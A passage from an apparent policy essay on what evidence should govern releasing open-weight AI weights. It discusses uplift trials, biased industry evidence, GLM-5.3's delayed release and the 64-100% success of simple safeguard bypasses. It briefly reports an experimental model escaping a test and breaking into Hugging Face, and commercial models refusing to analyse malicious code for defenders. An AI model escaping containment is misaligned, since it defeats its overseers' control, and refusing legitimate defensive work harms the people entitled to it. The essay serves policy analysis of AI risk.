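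The argument for delay answers this criticism only if it counts such losses. The invented example counts them, and delay is the worse choice under several assumptions. For example, releasing now is better if the study has less than about a 12% chance of settling whether the model is dangerous, because officials will probably be as uncertain after a year as they were before. Sunstein himself accepted weaker forms of precaution, which hold that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. This is close to what the critics want, provided they can name a study and a date by which it should finish.

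Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that no one can put a meaningful number on the chance of catastrophe. There is no record of comparable disasters to calculate a frequency from, so a figure such as 5% may only express someone's hunch. If so, the example is misleadingly precise when officials apply it to real models.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) proposes pricing the most severe AI risks, as the US government has for years required insurers to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers can learn from at least some past attacks, but nobody has yet seen an AI-assisted pandemic. Pricing would make the assumptions behind the estimates explicit without showing that they are right.

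Defenders of delay can also reply that doubt about the probabilities affects both sides. An official who allows an irreversible release at once, with a good study a year away, is acting as if the danger were very unlikely, with a chance below about 1.1% in the example. Officials can choose without an exact probability, but they need some reason to think it is above or below such a threshold. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that officials cannot have such a reason, the arithmetic supports neither immediate release nor delay.

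## What evidence can be had before release

Officials who must justify placing a model above or below a threshold need evidence before the weights are public. Whether they can get it in time depends on what kind of evidence the rule requires.

| What a rule could ask for | Can it exist before release? | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | Not for the model in question, only for earlier or closed ones | Victims, police, security firms |
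| Measured marginal risk | Yes, if someone runs a comparison with a baseline | The developer, or researchers with early access |
| Dangerous capability in tests | Yes | The developer, or a government testing body with early access |
| A positive showing of safety | Yes in principle, but hard for a very capable open-weight model | The developer |

A rule that requires proof of actual harm from a model can never stop that model's release. The people who see the harm also have to trace it to the model, and the developer of an open-weight model can't help much because it doesn't see what users do.

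Researchers can measure marginal risk before release with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model. Anthropic has run several in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of the company's Claude model without its safeguards. The comparison isolates how much the model helps beyond what the internet provides, though someone with a good plan would still have much to do to get a working weapon.

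Capability tests are quicker because they need no human participants. They measure what a model can do but not how much it adds to what people could already do. The results also come too late if testers get the model when everyone else does. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed its assessment on 8 July.

Requiring developers to show that a model is safe is the most demanding standard for open weights, because they must also account for altered versions of the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, explains that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case. Testers get closer to the true worst case by altering the model themselves, as an attacker would. A developer can meet the standard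 fairly easily if the model remains incapable of anything dangerous even after alteration. Otherwise, the case for safety depends on safeguards that survive alteration, and current ones typically don't. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is among the most durable protections, but a user can still supply the missing information later.

### Why the evidence is skewed

All four standards depend on somebody looking for evidence and publishing it. In their February 2025 paper on the pitfalls of evidence-based policy, Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased and that a policy relying on it will therefore neglect some risks.

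One cause of biased evidence is selective disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers couldn't learn from them. Another cause is that some problems are easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but its subtler associations are harder to detect and may persist after the open prejudice has gone. Evidence from experience can also mislead. Nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

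Industry also pays for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues compare this with tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies funded research that cast doubt on the dangers and then argued that the science was too uncertain to justify action. They also invite readers to guess the sources of three undated quotations, which come from a cancer doctor testifying to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, a physicist opposing climate action in 1990, and a group of members of Congress writing about California's AI bill in 2024.

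The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from a demand for evidence, but it doesn't make the demand wrong. In 1965 a large body of research already linked smoking to cancer, while the evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks was thin in 2024. The comparison works best where companies hold relevant evidence that they haven't published. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one camp.

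Casper and colleagues' sharpest charge concerns undisclosed company ties among Bommasani, Arora and their co-authors on a 2024 article. A note mentioned unlisted affiliations, but Casper and colleagues objected four months later that readers still could not tell what the interests were.

### Rules that produce evidence

The paper's main proposal depends on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to test, document and report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a mandatory nutrition label is process regulation.

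Casper and colleagues accept that a limited understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they think it strengthens the case for process regulation, which requires companies to look for dangers and report what they find. Waiting for more evidence before adopting these rules delays the collection of that evidence.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and reports of serious incidents. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the United States had adopted one, its AI safety institute.

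Legally requiring companies to record dangers matters because they have a reason not to. Lawyers commonly warn engineers that an email about a design flaw may later be used against their employer in court. A company that keeps no such records is safer from lawsuits, unless the law requires them.

Critics could object that paperwork is a burden and that reporting duties lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised the most burdensome steps, and that stricter rules would follow only if policymakers found the information persuasive. The first reply is weaker for open-weight developers, since those three companies sell mainly closed models. A university that publishes a model may have no testing staff, and it can't report on users it doesn't see. Process rules can favour closed developers unless officials account for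 open ones when writing them.

### How far the two sides agree

In July 2025, all 17 people who wrote the 2024 call for evidence joined three new colleagues in publishing a fuller position, which was much closer to that of their critics. They acknowledged that calls for evidence had sometimes been used to justify inaction, as with tobacco and fossil fuels. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also listed their business interests, such as Ion Stoica's position as executive chairman of Databricks.

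Both sides now want governments to actively seek evidence instead of waiting for it. Casper and colleagues would require risk assessments, while the July paper proposes incentives for testing and reserves mandates mainly for disclosure. The July paper also still uses marginal risk to decide which dangers deserve a response. It suggests agreeing in advance on how a government will respond to particular evidence, which would let people who disagree about how likely a danger is still agree on a rule. But neither side specifies what finding would justify withholding a model's weights, so they agree much more about collecting evidence than about using it.

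### What a reassuring result allows

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that provides the kind of evidence both groups want. They had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some with only the internet. Access to the models did not significantly affect whether novices completed a core set of tasks. The trial is better evidence than a written plan or a quiz, because a lack of practical laboratory skill may be what stops most novices.

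The reassurance the trial gives depends partly on its size. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete the tasks with the internet alone and a model doubled this to 10%. A trial of 153 people, split evenly, would have at most about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A null result on a task that few people manage is therefore compatible with a fairly large effect, though it is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent virologists.

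The result is also limited to particular models and people. It supports publishing the weights of a model about as capable as those in the trial, at least for novices doing these tasks. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, who might use the same help better, or about models released a year later. Trials with people are slow, and this one appeared more than six months after the models it tested. If open models trail closed ones in biology by only the four to seven months that AISI found in cyber skills, then to learn much before an open equivalent arrives, officials would have to start a trial as soon as a closed model is released.

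Before release, developers can test a version of their model that they have deliberately made more dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The altered versions did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, but were perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI counted these results among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

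This evaluation attempted to measure marginal risk before release, and it tested the model as an attacker might change it. The o3 baseline deserves some scrutiny, though, because OpenAI could monitor people who used o3 and cut them off. An open model with the same abilities would therefore be riskier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes more generally that a capability tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one. Comparing the model with existing open models avoids this problem, but that baseline rises with each release.

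Few developers do as much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. Casper co-authored the study, which the research institute RAND published. A model that fails the standards may still be harmless. But if proof of added risk is required before restricting open weights, most developers aren't running the tests that might supply it.

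### GLM-5.3

Z.ai tested its next model, GLM-5.3, before publishing the weights. It announced the model on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners examined the model during the delay. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

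Z.ai had built three layers of protection. It screened requests before they reached the model, checked their purpose while the model was working, and trained the model to refuse dangerous ones. In August it said openly that only the training would still work once people had the weights, as the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) later reported in *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*.

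Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability and safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, five weeks after the model's weights came out. They work at Anthropic, which had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because of that model's hacking ability. On ExploitBench, a test of building complete attacks on software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a gap small enough to be chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

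Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", while also helping defenders. They compared what an attacker could get from each model, which is closer to marginal risk than a capability score is. They did not measure how many more attacks would succeed against real targets with working defences.

Anthropic has an interest in the finding, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and the report makes closed access look safer. CAISI's own assessment, published twelve days earlier, offers some check. It ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. But CAISI also has an interest, since it is part of the US government and the United States is China's main rival in AI. Z.ai has money at stake too. A month after the launch, it said that 100 security companies had built GLM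 models into their products, which is also evidence that defenders find them useful.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that the case for banning open models was weaker because, after more than a month, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws had become known as "Black October", and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Disclosures are not attacks, and these do not show that open models in particular were to blame. Still, an official relying on observed harm would have seen the evidence change considerably within four weeks, and could not have recalled the model at either point.

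Evidence of benefits can also arrive late. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because American commercial models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Tests for dangerous abilities alone would have missed this use.

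### Compulsory tests for open and closed models

In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that testing should settle whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, and that neither question should "be decided in advance". He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

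Mandatory testing before release would give officials evidence of dangerous capability in time to use it, and perhaps evidence of marginal risk as well. It would also partly resolve the dispute about who must prove what. Developers would have to meet the procedural requirement of submitting to tests, but a government could still insist on evidence of danger before imposing the substantive restriction of blocking a release. Amodei's post does not say what test result would count as failing.

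The time and money needed for testing depend heavily on what the tests include. CAISI took about three weeks to test GLM-5.2. In the invented example, delaying release by that long would lose about 0.6 units of benefit, compared with 10 for a year-long study. A laboratory trial takes far longer than three weeks, and altering a large model to test its worst behaviour requires computing power and specialists. Exempting weak models spares most small developers the delay and expense, but a university group that built a highly capable model would still bear the expense unless the government paid for the tests.

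Amodei accepts that the tests would have to cover China too, which is the harder problem. Stoica, speaking to Hall, doubted that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. Z.ai's conduct gives slightly more hope. It delayed GLM-5.3 and then helped write a framework under which developers suspend the release of models that cross set limits, though the framework is voluntary. Without an agreement, the US government can test a Chinese open-weight model before release only if the developer shares it.

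Who writes the tests also matters. Stoica questions leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies, and a test designed by those companies could have that result. Requiring a model to keep its safeguards after any alteration would in practice ban capable open-weight models, because they would nearly always fail with present techniques. If testers examine each model only as its developer released it, they will miss the changes that anyone with the weights can make. Testing altered versions against a fixed baseline would be fairer, but someone has to choose the baseline and the pass mark.

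Even a neutral tester has to decide what software and permissions to give the model. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions. The same weights can be far more dangerous with software that lets them run code and act on their own. A government body could set these test conditions in public and revise them as the software improves. Casper and colleagues propose that independent assessors publish their access, methods and findings, and the July 2025 statement calls for testers to disclose whether the developer paid them and how much time they had. Those rules would not remove the commercial interests, but they would let outsiders see when a developer had too much influence over its own test or a competitor's.
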